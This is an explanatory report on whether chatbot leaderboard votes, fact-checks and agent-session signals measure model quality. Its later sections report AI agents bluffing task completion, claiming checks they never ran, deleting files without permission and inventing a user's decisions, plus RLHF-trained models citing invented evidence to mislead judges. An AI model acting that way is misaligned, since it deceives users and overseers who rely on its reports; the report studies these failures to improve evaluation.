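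The pattern barely changed when the analysis let the effect of formatting vary by subject, so a simple difference in topics is unlikely to explain it. Differences in people's goals or in the quality of the first answers could still explain it. The analysis also counts formatting in all of a model's replies up to the vote, including early ones that the voter may have stopped thinking about.

An experiment could test the researchers' explanation by showing people the same content with or without the formatting, chosen at random. If the explanation is right, the formatting should affect more votes after one turn than after several.

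### From single turns to whole conversations

A person could vote on the replies at every turn and still end up with a poor conversation. Before ChatGPT existed, *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared several evaluation methods, including votes on each turn and judgments of whole conversations, using versions of Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot. In one method, paid workers chose between two models' replies at each of six turns, and the chosen reply became part of the conversation. In another, workers read two complete conversations and picked the speaker they would prefer to talk to for a long time.

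The best method for telling two models apart depended on the models. BlenderBot won more turns than a version without dialogue training in 93% of conversations, but readers of whole conversations preferred it only 70% of the time. The researchers suspect that a nonsensical reply is more obvious to someone in the middle of the chat. Against a much smaller BlenderBot, the large one won most turns in 49% of conversations, and readers of whole conversations preferred it 56% of the time. The turn-by-turn figures come from an average of about 40 conversations per comparison, so the gap between 49% and 56% could be chance.

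The first turn was misleading when comparing the large and small BlenderBot models. The large model did very poorly on that turn, possibly because it was less likely to begin with "Hi" or "Hello". Workers preferred its replies 48% of the time over all six turns, but 52% when the researchers left out the first turn.

When workers chatted with a single model, their overall mark for it was more closely linked to their ratings of the later turns than to their ratings of the earlier ones. Smith and colleagues think the workers may have remembered the later turns better. An overall mark therefore doesn't weigh all turns equally, and a strong finish may make up for a weak start.

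Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *INTERMT*, collected both kinds of judgment on a larger scale, for conversations that mix text and images. AI agents wrote the conversations, and human workers rated both individual turns and whole conversations. Models trained on the turn-level preferences could predict the conversation-level ones, and the reverse also worked, but predicting from turns to conversations was harder. The researchers attribute this to the fact that preferences about a single turn depend on the immediate context.

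They also found conversations in which each reply scored well but the chatbot drifted from what the user wanted and left out important steps. Their guidelines describe a lesson on drawing a cat, which should go from the outline to the face, then the proportions, and finally the colour. A chatbot that asks for colour before there is an outline has failed, even if its picture of a coloured cat is attractive.

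Early preferences helped predict later ones. Models trained on more of the opening turns predicted more accurately which replies people would prefer afterwards, although the benefit shrank for turns further ahead.

### Turn-level and conversation-level rankings

The most direct comparison of rankings is in *UXBench Pro* by Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026). They gave seven assistants 1,000 requests drawn from conversations in which users of a Chinese chatbot had expressed dissatisfaction. A language model simulating the user continued each conversation and rated its progress towards the goal from 1 to 5. A reward model, trained on human choices to predict which reply people will prefer, compared the assistants' single replies and their whole conversations.

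The rankings based on single replies and on whole conversations were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean identical order. Qwen3.7-Max came first and DeepSeek-v4-pro second in both. Of the 21 pairs of assistants, 17 kept the same order. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from fifth on single replies to third on whole conversations, while Hunyuan-3 fell from third to fifth. The gap between the best and worst assistants was about half as large on whole conversations as on single replies.

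The single-reply ranking also agreed fairly well with how often the simulated user reached its goal, with a correlation of 0.86. But Qwen3.7-Max, which had the best single replies, fully solved the problem in only 37.5% of conversations, compared with 41.4% for DeepSeek-v4-pro.

These correlations offer some support for turn-level votes, but seven assistants are too few to estimate them precisely. The same reward model also produced both the single-reply and whole-conversation rankings, so any fixed bias in it would make them look more alike. Hong and colleagues tested the model on real users' choices between pairs of replies. It matched those choices 77% of the time, or 82% when it also had a profile of the user, while human annotators averaged 83%. That test did not cover whole conversations, which are harder for AI judges. In the study by Chen and colleagues, general-purpose models agreed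 with people about 60% of the time on single turns and markedly less often on whole conversations.

The simulated user also gave up on some conversations, but how often it did so was almost unrelated to how often the assistant solved problems. Claude Opus 4.8 solved a middling share, yet the user gave up on 4.7% of its conversations, the highest rate of any assistant. It ended two thirds of its first replies with an offer to do more, nearly twice as often as any other assistant. Its conversations also ended early more often, sometimes with the user satisfied and sometimes not. Hong and colleagues caution that this may partly reflect how their simulated user decides when to stop.

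Abandoned conversations ended with very little progress towards the goal, with each assistant averaging between 1.3 and 1.7 out of 5. The average score for how easy the replies were to read and absorb never fell below 3.

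## Do votes punish errors that take time to find?

Many voters will not notice when a reply that is easy to read and well organised is wrong. On 14 July 2026 Arena launched an optional version of its leaderboard that factors in whether replies are true. Arena's reason was that fact-checking by hand is slow, so votes may not always reflect accuracy.

### How Arena checks the facts

Arena takes a random sample of battles and breaks each reply into single claims. It keeps only claims that a web search could settle, such as the president's age, and drops those it couldn't, such as whether the president is doing a good job. AI agents then search for evidence on each claim and estimate the probability that it is true. Arena corrects these estimates using a set of claims it has already verified, then averages the corrected estimates for each reply.

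Suppose a tenant asks two models how much notice a landlord must give before entering a flat. The claims in A's reply have an average probability of 0.95, written p_A, and those in B's reply have an average of 0.75. Arena turns the gap into a result between 0 and 1:

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(p_A − p_B)/τ)).

The constant τ controls how much a given gap counts. Arena sets it so that these results vary about as much as the votes do. If τ were 0.2, A would get 0.73 of a win and B 0.27.

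Arena then looks for the single set of Bradley-Terry scores that best fits the votes and the fact-checks together. Leaving aside a small term that discourages extreme scores, it minimises

(1 − w) × L_votes + w × L_facts.

Each L measures how badly the scores fit one kind of evidence, and w is the weight on facts, which Arena sets at 25%. The blended score is therefore roughly a weighted average in which votes count three times as much as facts. First and seventh place were 24 points apart in November 2026. A model that far ahead of a rival on votes would lose its lead if it were more than about 72 points behind on facts.

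A model can avoid false claims by making none, so Arena needs a rule for replies that decline to answer:

| What the two replies contain | Result on facts |
|---|---|
| Checkable claims in both | The formula above |
| Claims in one only, true on the whole | Tie |
| Claims in one only, false on the whole | Win for the reply without claims |
| No checkable claims in either | Arena leaves the battle out and counts only the vote |

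If A tells the tenant the wrong notice period and B says it depends on the lease, B wins on facts. If A gives the right period, the two models tie on facts, although only A has told the tenant something useful. A model that never gives a definite answer can therefore never lose on facts. Arena relies on the other 75% of the score to penalize such a model, because people rarely vote for an empty answer.

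### What Arena found

Arena has checked more than 2 million claims, from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 battles between models that search the web. At least one reply contained a checkable claim in 76% of the text battles. Text replies averaged five claims each, and 87% of the claims were true. Search replies averaged nearly ten, of which 89% were true.

Small error rates add up over a whole reply, as they do over a long task. If errors fell at random, half of text replies with five claims and 69% of search replies with ten would contain at least one false claim. Errors tend to cluster in the same replies, so the true shares are probably lower.

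Across models, scores based on votes had only a weak positive correlation with scores based on facts. Most of the top models by votes lost points as Arena gave more weight to facts. OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models generally rose or held steady, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or held steady. Meta's muse-spark-1.1 and Baidu's ernie-5.1 fell sharply. Nearly every company's newer models have done better in votes than its older ones, but only OpenAI's have become steadily more factual. Google's most factual models are still the Gemini 2.5 series from 2025.

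Because the score is an average, a reply with 18 true claims and two false ones scores 0.9, lower than a reply with a single true claim. The average also counts the wrong year for a film as much as the wrong dose of a medicine. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* acknowledges that the checking is "very pedantic" and may not match what people find most useful, which is one reason for keeping the weight at 25%.

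Arena counts a claim as true if credible sources on the web support it, but such sources can be wrong. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a smaller fact-check done by hand, found "zombie statistics", false figures that even reputable sources such as Encyclopaedia Britannica sometimes repeat. Arena's agents would probably count these as true. A web search also can't check a claim about the conversation itself, such as a coding assistant's statement that it ran the tests.

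The checkers are also language models, so they may miss the same errors as the models they check. In September 2026 Arena reported that AI judges choose their own replies 70% more often than people choose them. Checking one claim at a time against web pages should reduce this favouritism, since the checker doesn't have to choose between replies, but may not remove it.

### What a mistake costs in votes

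The weak correlation across models does not prove that voters ignore errors. Models differ in many other ways that voters care about, and if most models make mistakes at similar rates, voters who punish every mistake will lower those models' scores by similar amounts. Testing whether voters punish errors requires comparing replies within battles.

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, did this for 128,317 English-language Arena battles from 2024 and 2025. A language model, GLM 5.2, marked every reply for accuracy from 0 to 10. The researchers then estimated how much a lower mark reduced a reply's chance of winning, holding constant its style and the model that wrote it. Differences between models accounted for only 9% of the variation in accuracy, and the rest was among replies from the same model. This helps explain how voters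 could care about accuracy and still produce a leaderboard that barely reflects it.

For the average user and prompt, their estimates imply the following:

| Accuracy of the other reply | Chance that a perfect reply beats it | Equivalent lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 53% | 23 |
| 7 | 57% | 50 |
| 5 | 62% | 87 |
| 3 | 79% | 226 |
| 1 | 95% | 504 |

Voters punish gross errors much more than small ones. The average user picks a reply marked 7 over one marked 3 in 73% of cases. But a reply marked 7 would beat a perfect one about 52% of the time if it were one standard deviation longer.

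Accuracy counted for less on prompts where the winning answers tend to be long and heavily formatted. On prompts one standard deviation further in that direction, a perfect reply beat one marked 7 only 54% of the time. In the main analysis, 16% of users gave accuracy no weight. That estimate assumes that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. Without this assumption, a model in which 10% of users mildly prefer them fits the data equally well.

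Voters may be somewhat better at punishing these errors than the estimates suggest, because random mistakes in GLM 5.2's marks make votes look less closely tied to accuracy than they are. GLM 5.2 saw only the prompt and the reply. When a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, marked a sample, the two agreed on whether accuracy was low, middling or high for an estimated 81% of replies. But voters may well have missed the same errors that GLM 5.2 missed, and those errors don't appear in the marks.

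### Second opinions on votes

Another way to test votes is to have someone else judge the same replies more carefully. In the harshest result, Surge AI reviewed 500 votes from Arena's leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its examples, the winning reply told a cook that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so a recipe for the rectangular pan would make nearly twice as much batter as the round one is meant for. In another, the winning reply was wrong about when a line in *The Wizard of Oz* is said, and the losing reply was right.

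Surge attributes such votes to people who skim for two seconds and pick the longer, bolder answer. Its examples show that voters sometimes reward false answers, but the 52% is hard to interpret. Surge doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who judged them, or how many of the disagreements concerned facts. If each judgment were a simple choice between two replies, voters would have agreed with Surge's reviewers less often than chance. That would be hard to reconcile with the clear preference for accuracy that Fradkin and colleagues found. If ties and "both are bad" votes counted as disagreements whenever the reviewers picked a winner, the figure is weaker evidence against the voters.

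Surge also has a commercial interest in the answer. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* notes that Surge is one of the companies that use public benchmarks to help sell research, data or evaluation services. Surge sells evaluation by people it has selected, so it benefits from a finding that unpaid voters are careless.

When Arena introduced the fact-checks, it addressed Surge's complaint without mentioning Surge. It argued that rewarding style is not a mistake in itself, because a chatbot has to communicate well, and that the problem is a stylish reply that hides clear errors. Unlike Surge, Arena concluded that votes should be combined with a second measure, and it kept votes as the larger part of the score.

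Other reviews, of votes on specialised sites, have been more favourable to the voters. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked three experts to judge 100 battles between models with web search. *SciArena* (2025) describes a site where researchers compare answers about scientific literature. Three of the paper's authors reviewed a sample of the votes. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), which covers a programming site, two experienced programmers ran the code from 470 sessions and made their own choices without seeing the original votes.

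| Votes reviewed | Reviewers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 500 on Arena | Surge AI | Disagreed with 52% |
| 100 on Search Arena | Three experts | Agreed with 68%, leaving out ties |
| 133 on *SciArena* | Three of the site's authors | 74% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable, 9% incorrect |
| 470 on *BigCodeArena* | Two programmers | Agreed with 80% and 86% |

The two programmers agreed with each other 83% of the time, so the original voters matched the programmers about as well as the programmers matched each other. That may be because the site runs the code, which makes a broken button or a blank page easy to see. Voters on Search Arena have to open the links and read them. The studies can't prove this explanation, because they also used different models, standards and ways of handling ties, and the *SciArena* team had an interest in finding that its votes were good.

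Agreement between programmers and voters is also a limited test of the votes. The programmers had ten minutes per comparison, so they could have missed a bug that appears only with a month of real data as easily as the voter did. An expert who disagrees with a vote can be wrong because, as Miroyan and colleagues point out, only the person who wrote the prompt knows what they wanted.

### Judges with little time

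Controlled studies avoid some of these problems because the researchers know which answers are wrong. Two older studies are still informative about human judges, although the models they used are long out of date.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of paid crowdworkers to check 900 texts for specific faults, such as factual errors, repetition or a refusal to answer. A separate group gave each text an overall mark from 1 to 5. A refusal lowered the overall mark more than any other fault, which supports Arena's expectation that a model that avoids answering will do worse in votes. Factual errors found by the first group lowered the mark much less.

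The researchers then told the models to write either cautiously or with authority, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers. They also checked 300 examples for each type of fault. Although the crowdworkers had been told to look for factual errors, they found fewer than the researchers did, especially in assertive replies. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious replies than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, partly because cautious replies were shorter and made fewer claims.

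Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, put judges under a time limit. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training. In the main experiment, 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering each saw a question about a story, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They also had the story, but only three minutes to judge, and the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take perhaps 15 minutes to read. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, so they had a better reason to be careful than most voters do.

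Even before preference training, the judges were wrong about 41% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Preference training, which used a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes, made the model's answers no more accurate, but judges approved them more often. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, judges accepted 47% of its answers before and 70% after. The trained model quoted invented evidence and argued consistently for one answer, whereas the original had sometimes switched from one answer to the other.

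In a second experiment, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it. They accepted 30% of the faulty programs the model wrote before training and 48% of those it wrote after, although they spent slightly longer on the later ones (an average of 558 seconds, up from 540). Some of the faulty programs passed every test a student wrote. The training in this experiment had rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest tests of each problem, so it had favoured code that works in easy cases.

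*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, seriously challenges the part of this result that concerns training. They examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that, in about 86% to 88% of cases, the model could not have worked out the right answer. The reward model never saw the story, so the model could only learn to sound right. When they gave both models the full story, and also used a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They reran only the version whose reward model was based on Arena votes, and did not repeat the tests on people.

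Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argued that many companies also cut long texts to save computing power, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates the limits of real people, who can't check a long document in a few minutes. The second argument is partly convincing, but given the critics' result, the original experiment still can't show how often ordinary preference training misleads people.

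The evidence about the judges is stronger. A model that had learned to argue without knowing the facts persuaded people who had the whole story but not enough time to read it. They were much like a voter who could look up every claim in a reply but doesn't.

### Missed or forgiven

When a false reply wins a battle, the voter may have missed the error, or may have seen it and preferred the reply anyway. A voter who missed the error might regret the vote on learning of it, while one who saw it has already judged how much it matters, and may be right. The vote is the same in both cases, and the estimates of Fradkin and colleagues can't distinguish them either.

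Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to check, in about 800 conversations, whether each cited web page supported the claim beside it. An increase of one standard deviation in supporting citations was associated with 33% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in irrelevant citations with 31% higher odds. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. These are correlations, but it seems unlikely that many people would knowingly value an irrelevant source as highly as a relevant one. Most voters probably saw the links and didn't open them.

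People also miss errors when asked directly about accuracy. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants judged chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Their accuracy ratings averaged 3.78 for correct answers and 3.63 for incorrect ones. The subject also influenced their ratings, which were lower for medical answers than for the others. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, which suggests they accepted its answers without checking them.

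A user who knows the subject can easily spot an error that others may miss. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* examined 50 conversations and found 12 replies with factual claims. Nine of those replies contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a figure that was slightly off or an invented book attributed to a real author. Twice, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. But one user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the chatbot until it made something up.

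It is harder to show that voters forgive errors, though they must often do so. Arena compares a detailed reply that is 90% true with a very short one that is entirely true, and suggests that people would prefer the short one only when the stakes are extremely high. Someone planning a quiz night might reasonably choose 18 good questions and two bad ones over a single good question, provided they know which two are bad and can throw them out beforehand rather than discover them during the quiz.

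Arena could measure how often voters forgive errors, rather than miss them, by showing some voters the fact-check after they vote and asking them to choose again. Voters who changed their choice would have missed the error, and those who kept it would have accepted the error.

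## Do the models that win votes also do best at long tasks?

Many people now give a chatbot a whole job to do. A shopkeeper might ask for a web page that tracks stock, and an agent may take dozens of steps to build one that works. Small differences in reliability grow over that many steps, so the model that wins votes on single replies may not be the best one for the job. Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked models on this kind of work.

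### Scoring a whole session

The newer leaderboard, Agent Arena, uses sessions from the site's Agent Mode, in which one agent can search the web, write files and run commands on a computer (Arena, 2026). In one week around the launch, users submitted 160,480 tasks. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%, followed by research and planning at about 11% each. The agent used tools 16 or 17 times in the average session, and by the end of almost a third of sessions, the model was taking in at least 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Most users began by handing over a complete job. After the first response, they took back control far more often than they gave the agent more.

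For the agent leaderboard, the site draws one model at random at the start of a session, rather than setting up a battle, and normally keeps that model until the end. Arena (2026) notes that the site may switch models if a response looks likely to fail and break the session. The user never learns the model's name. Because the model stays the same, the user sees how it responds to corrections of its own work. Voters on Arena's redesigned battle page rarely see this, since the site draws new models after every vote.

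By November 2026 the ranking combined four measurements, which Arena calls signals:

| Signal | What raises a model's score | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | The user's last click on a task is "approve" | The user |
| Praise against complaint | The user praises the work more often than they complain | The user |
| Steerability | Replies need few corrections, and corrections work the first time | The user |
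| Bash reliability | Few of the model's commands fail through its own mistakes | The record of commands |

Bash is a program that lets an agent control a computer by typing commands.

Arena rewrote two of these signals in the autumn because the original versions rewarded the wrong thing. Steerability at first measured only how often a model fixed a mistake after a correction. Suppose two models each write 100 replies. One needs 2 corrections and fixes 1 of the mistakes, while the other needs 20 and fixes 16. The original rule would give the first model 50% and the second 80%, although the second model's user had to correct it ten times as often and was left with four unfixed mistakes instead of one. On 30 September, Arena changed the rule to count every reply it can judge, so a model now gets credit for being right the first time, and repeated corrections lower its score more than a single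 one.

The bash signal had a similar fault. It measured how quickly a model recovered from a failed command, so a model whose commands never failed got no credit. Since 12 October it has measured failures per command. Arena has also dropped the signal that penalised models for calling tools that do not exist, one of its original five.

### From sessions to scores

For each signal, let Y be the result of a session, such as 1 if the user approved the finished task and 0 if not. Arena compares the result to expect from one model with the result to expect from an average model. If there are M models, the effect of model m is

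τ_m = E[Y | m] − (1/M) Σ E[Y | j],

where E[Y | j] is the average result when model j does the work, and the sum runs over all the models.

The site doesn't have to send every model the same number of sessions, so the calculation needs weights. Let p_i be the probability that session i would get the model it did get, and give that session the weight w_i = 1/(M p_i). In its simplest form, the estimate is

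τ̂_m = Ȳ_m − (Σ w_i Y_i) / (Σ w_i),

where Ȳ_m is the plain average over model m's own sessions. Arena calls this kind of estimator self-normalised, because it divides by the sum of the weights. It also gives recent sessions more weight.

Suppose the site divides 1,000 sessions among three models, sending half to A, which is new, and a quarter each to B and C. Users approve 60% of A's tasks, 50% of B's and 40% of C's. The plain average over all sessions is 52.5%, because A handled half of them. With the weights, each of A's sessions counts as two thirds of a session and each of the others as one and a third, which lowers the average to 50%. A's effect on task completion is therefore +10 percentage points, B's is 0 and C's is −10.

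Arena calculates a model's effect on each signal and takes the plain average of those effects. If A's effects on the other three signals are +6, −2 and +2 points, its overall score is +4. The score also depends on which other models are compared. If a fourth model is added and users approve 70% of its tasks, the average rises to 55% and A's effect on completion falls to +5, even though A works as well as before.

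Random assignment is the main strength of this method. If users chose their own models, the best-known model might get the hardest jobs and look worse than it is. But random assignment only makes the sessions comparable at the start. Arena bases task completion on explicit approval and disapproval, and a frustrated user may leave without giving either. If users do this more often with one model than with another, the first model's completion score will be too high.

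### Two leaderboards in one week

In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, different models led Arena's vote leaderboard for everyday chat and its agent leaderboard. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first on votes but fourth on agent work, according to 杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews. Gemini 4 Argon was second on votes and eleventh on agent work.

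Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on agent work. On votes, it ranked seventh in IT之家's weekly round-up, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), and eighth on Arena's own page for 22 November, one point behind Claude Opus 4.6. The difference between the two vote rankings is unimportant, because IT之家 gives Fable's score a margin of error of nine points.

Carbon's 25-point lead over Fable on Arena's page is more than sampling error would explain, but voters would still choose Carbon in only 53.6% of battles with a clear winner. Fable's lead on agent work was more decisive. IT之家 reports that Fable scored 27.4 percentage points above the average model, with a margin of error of 3 points, and that Claude Opus 5.5 was second at 19.1. The two Chinese reports both put Fable first but disagree about some of the lower places, possibly because the ranking changes as new sessions come in.

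Two other Arena leaderboards from the same week suggest an explanation other than voters choosing the wrong models. One ranks models on web development, using votes from people who compare the web pages and apps that the models build. The other, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), uses the Agent Arena method but includes only coding sessions. The table shows each model's best place on the three leaderboards.

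| Model | Votes on everyday chat | Votes on web development | Agent work on coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8th | 1st | 1st |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5th | 2nd | 2nd |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Below 15th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1st | 4th | 7th |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3rd | 6th | 4th |
| GPT-6 Astra | Below 15th | 7th | 8th |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2nd | Below 10th | Below 15th |

The same three models lead both coding leaderboards in the same order, although one is based on votes and the other on whole sessions. Much of the disagreement between chat votes and agent work may therefore come from the kind of work rather than from voting itself. Votes on web development would have been a good guide to choosing a coding agent, while votes on everyday chat would have been a poor one.

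Other differences make the leaderboards hard to compare, and IT之家 warns its readers against doing so. People who bring long jobs to Agent Mode are probably not typical of those who vote on chat replies. Models also run in different settings, which control how much reasoning they do before answering. On the Coding Index, Opus 5.5 scored 1,380 points in its "Max" setting and 1,315 in "High", a larger gap than the one between Opus 5.5 in "High" and Carbon. The chat leaderboard's top 15 includes only the "High" version. Arena now shows agent scores in points too, but they don't come from battles, so Fable's 107-point lead on the Coding Index can't be converted into a win rate.

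Arena may already have the data for a fairer test. Agent Mode shows "approve" and "disapprove" buttons after every turn, but the task completion signal uses only the last click on each task. Comparing each user's first and last clicks on a task would show how often users who approve at first still approve at the end, with the person, task and model held constant.

### What the lead costs

Fable led on coding, but its median coding task cost $33.11 and took an hour, while Carbon's cost $2.17 and took 17 minutes. A developer whose time is worth $100 an hour would need Fable to save about 19 minutes of their own time per task to cover the extra $31, even if they could do other work while they waited. Carbon is the more useful model for jobs it can finish.

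Fable was also not the best at getting users to confirm that a coding task was finished. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1,346, Fable 1,338 and Carbon 1,293. Arena weights the four signals equally, so Fable's large overall lead over Sonnet must come from the other three: more praise, fewer or better-handled corrections, and fewer failed commands. These reduce the time a user spends supervising, but a buyer who cares only about finished tasks has less reason to pay for Fable than its overall score suggests.

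Paying for more reasoning doesn't always help either. On the agent leaderboard of 13 August (Arena, 2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 12.2 percentage points above average in its "High" setting, at a median cost of $1.78 a task. In its "Max" setting, it scored 12.0 at $3.31. GLM 5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, scored 6.7 at 21 cents.

### Bugs that take several turns to fix

Agent Arena relies on users to say whether a job is done. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead used software bugs with known fixes, so that tests could check whether the agent had succeeded. The study gave 11 coding agents 72 tasks from 42 software projects. A language model simulated the developer reporting each bug and released information gradually. For example, if a program exports dates a day early, the simulated developer might first say only that the export looks off, then blame the wrong part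 of the code, and then give a useful hint in the third message.

After every turn, the researchers ran one set of tests that fails until the bug is fixed and another that checks that the agent has not broken anything else. Agents had up to five turns for each of the 50 tasks with one bug and up to eight for each of the 22 tasks with two linked bugs.

| Agent | Solved in 1 turn | Within 2 | Within 3 | Within 5 | Within 8 |
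|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 47.2% | 62.5% | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 56.9% | 66.7% | 79.2% | 80.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 19.4% | 37.5% | 51.4% | 63.9% | 65.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 58.3% | 76.4% | 80.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.1% | 27.8% | 36.1% | 51.4% | 56.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.5% | 38.9% | 55.6% | 77.8% | 81.9% |

Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks in one turn. Opus 5 led from the second turn to the sixth and tied with GPT-6 Astra at the seventh. Astra, which was ninth of the 11 models after the first turn, had solved the most tasks by the eighth. GLM-5.3 fell from third to tenth over the eight turns.

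Astra finished only one task ahead of Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, 59 to 58, so with only 72 tasks the order at the top could easily have been different. Fable refused some tasks, which the researchers counted as failures. The changes between the first turn and the last are harder to explain by chance. Fable began 14 tasks ahead of Astra and finished 4 behind, while Astra went from 4 tasks behind Kimi K3 to 18 ahead.

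Across all 11 agents, the published figures give a rank correlation of only about 0.15 between tasks solved in the first turn and tasks solved by the eighth. Between the second turn and the eighth, it is about 0.78. Some of that rise occurs simply because tasks solved early also count in the later totals, and 11 agents are too few for a precise estimate. Still, results after the second turn seem to have predicted the final ranking much better than results after the first.

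The first turn was a poor guide partly because the opening request often left out information the agent needed, and because tasks with two bugs were nearly impossible to finish in that turn. Wu and colleagues separately gave the four leading agents 42 single-turn tasks, with the full bug report at the start. Fable solved 78.6%, Opus 5 64.3%, Astra 61.9% and Grok 59.5%. Fable therefore has a substantial advantage on complete, well-described requests, and a developer who writes such requests might reasonably prefer it.

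Which agent is more useful also depends on how much each extra turn costs the developer. Wu and colleagues built this into a second score. For a task with a limit of K turns that an agent solves after k turns, the score is

(K + 1 − k) / K,

and an unsolved task scores 0. With a limit of five turns, success in the first turn earns 1 and success in the fifth earns 0.2. A turn in which the agent changes no code, perhaps because it asks a question, counts as half. On this measure Opus 5 came first with an average of 0.640, Fable second with 0.593, and Astra fourth with 0.561.

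This score assumes that a fix loses value steadily with each turn, which will suit some users better than others. Astra averaged 3.44 turns per task and Fable 3.14. Over 72 tasks, Astra needed about 22 more turns and solved four more tasks, or one extra task for every five or six extra turns. A developer who would otherwise spend an afternoon on an unsolved bug would accept the extra turns, but one who could fix it in ten minutes would not.

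The simulated developer also affects the results. Wu and colleagues based its changing behavior on 20,859 real sessions with a commercial coding assistant. Users stayed both clear about the problem and right about its cause for five turns in a row in only 0.72% of the sessions that changed code. The researchers also tested four agents on the 50 single-bug tasks with an ideal user who was always clear about the problem and right about its cause. Astra's score rose from 0.580 to 0.656 and Opus 5's from 0.668 to 0.688, so the gap between them fell by more than half. Kimi K3 did slightly worse with the ideal user.

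Opus 5 also helped run the evaluation in which it competed. It and GPT-5.6 Sol, another contestant, shared the jobs of playing the developer, judging the work and reviewing those judgments. The two swapped roles between tasks, and success depended mostly on the tests. That limits any favouritism, but Opus 5 may still have had an advantage in understanding messages it had written itself.

UserSWE measured success, not preference, so it doesn't show which first replies a human voter would have liked. But even a voter who could perfectly identify the working fixes after one turn would have picked Fable over Astra and GLM-5.3 over Grok. For a developer willing to continue for eight turns, Astra and Grok would have been the better choices.

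### Approval that comes too soon

People who use agents rarely have a hidden set of tests, so they judge whether a job is finished from what the agent tells them and any checks they make themselves. Arena examined its Agent Mode sessions and found that agents usually attempted every part of a request, and that the most common shortfall was leaving one part incomplete. A rarer but more serious problem, which Arena calls bluffing, was that the agent presented the result as complete when it could have pointed out the missing work.

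Bluffing can raise an agent's score on Agent Arena. Suppose an agent builds a family's spreadsheet of monthly bills, leaves out the last row, and reports that it has checked the total. The family will probably click "approve" and may say thank you. The agent then scores well on task completion and praise, and its steerability score doesn't suffer because nobody corrects it. Three of the four signals depend on what the user believes at the time. The family discovers the error only when the rent payment bounces, long after Arena has recorded the session as a success.

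In October 2026 Arena began to measure some of these failures directly. Its Alignment Index looks for three kinds:

- *Unauthorised action*: the agent goes beyond what the user asked for or allowed.
- *False attribution*: the agent attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts.
- *Deceptive completion*: the agent claims that a task is complete when it isn't.

The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. Arena reported that newer generations of models did better, with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they never performed. Grok 4.7, which Arena had added to its chat leaderboard in September, was outside the top 15 on votes in November.

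An index like this works best when the record of a session contradicts the agent's report. If the agent says it ran a check and the record shows no such command, the claim is false. But if the agent ran a poor check, the record may look fine even though the spreadsheet is wrong.

In 2026, researchers used a similar approach to examine 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. They looked for overselling, in which an agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete, or better tested, than the evidence showed. A language model read each session, and a second model tried to refute any severe finding. In the public part of the data, 1.8% of sessions contained a severe case, meaning a false claim that was blatant or had serious consequences.

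In one such case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a plan, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. Each time, the agent invented a choice and saved it as the user's decision. The user found out only because they noticed that nobody had asked them anything. In a milder case, which the user could check at a glance, an agent listed a new menu link as "verified working" although the page was behind a login it couldn't get past.

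A rate of 1.8% is low for a single session, but at that rate someone who starts ten sessions a week would meet about nine severe cases a year. The true rate may be higher, because the researchers counted a case as severe only when the session itself contained strong evidence. They also found it hard to detect agents that misled users by leaving something out. The figures can't be used to rank models, because people gave different models different work.

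Tests catch many false claims of success, but code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable. METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, to review fixes written by AI agents. After allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR estimated that they would reject about half of the fixes that had passed the automated tests.

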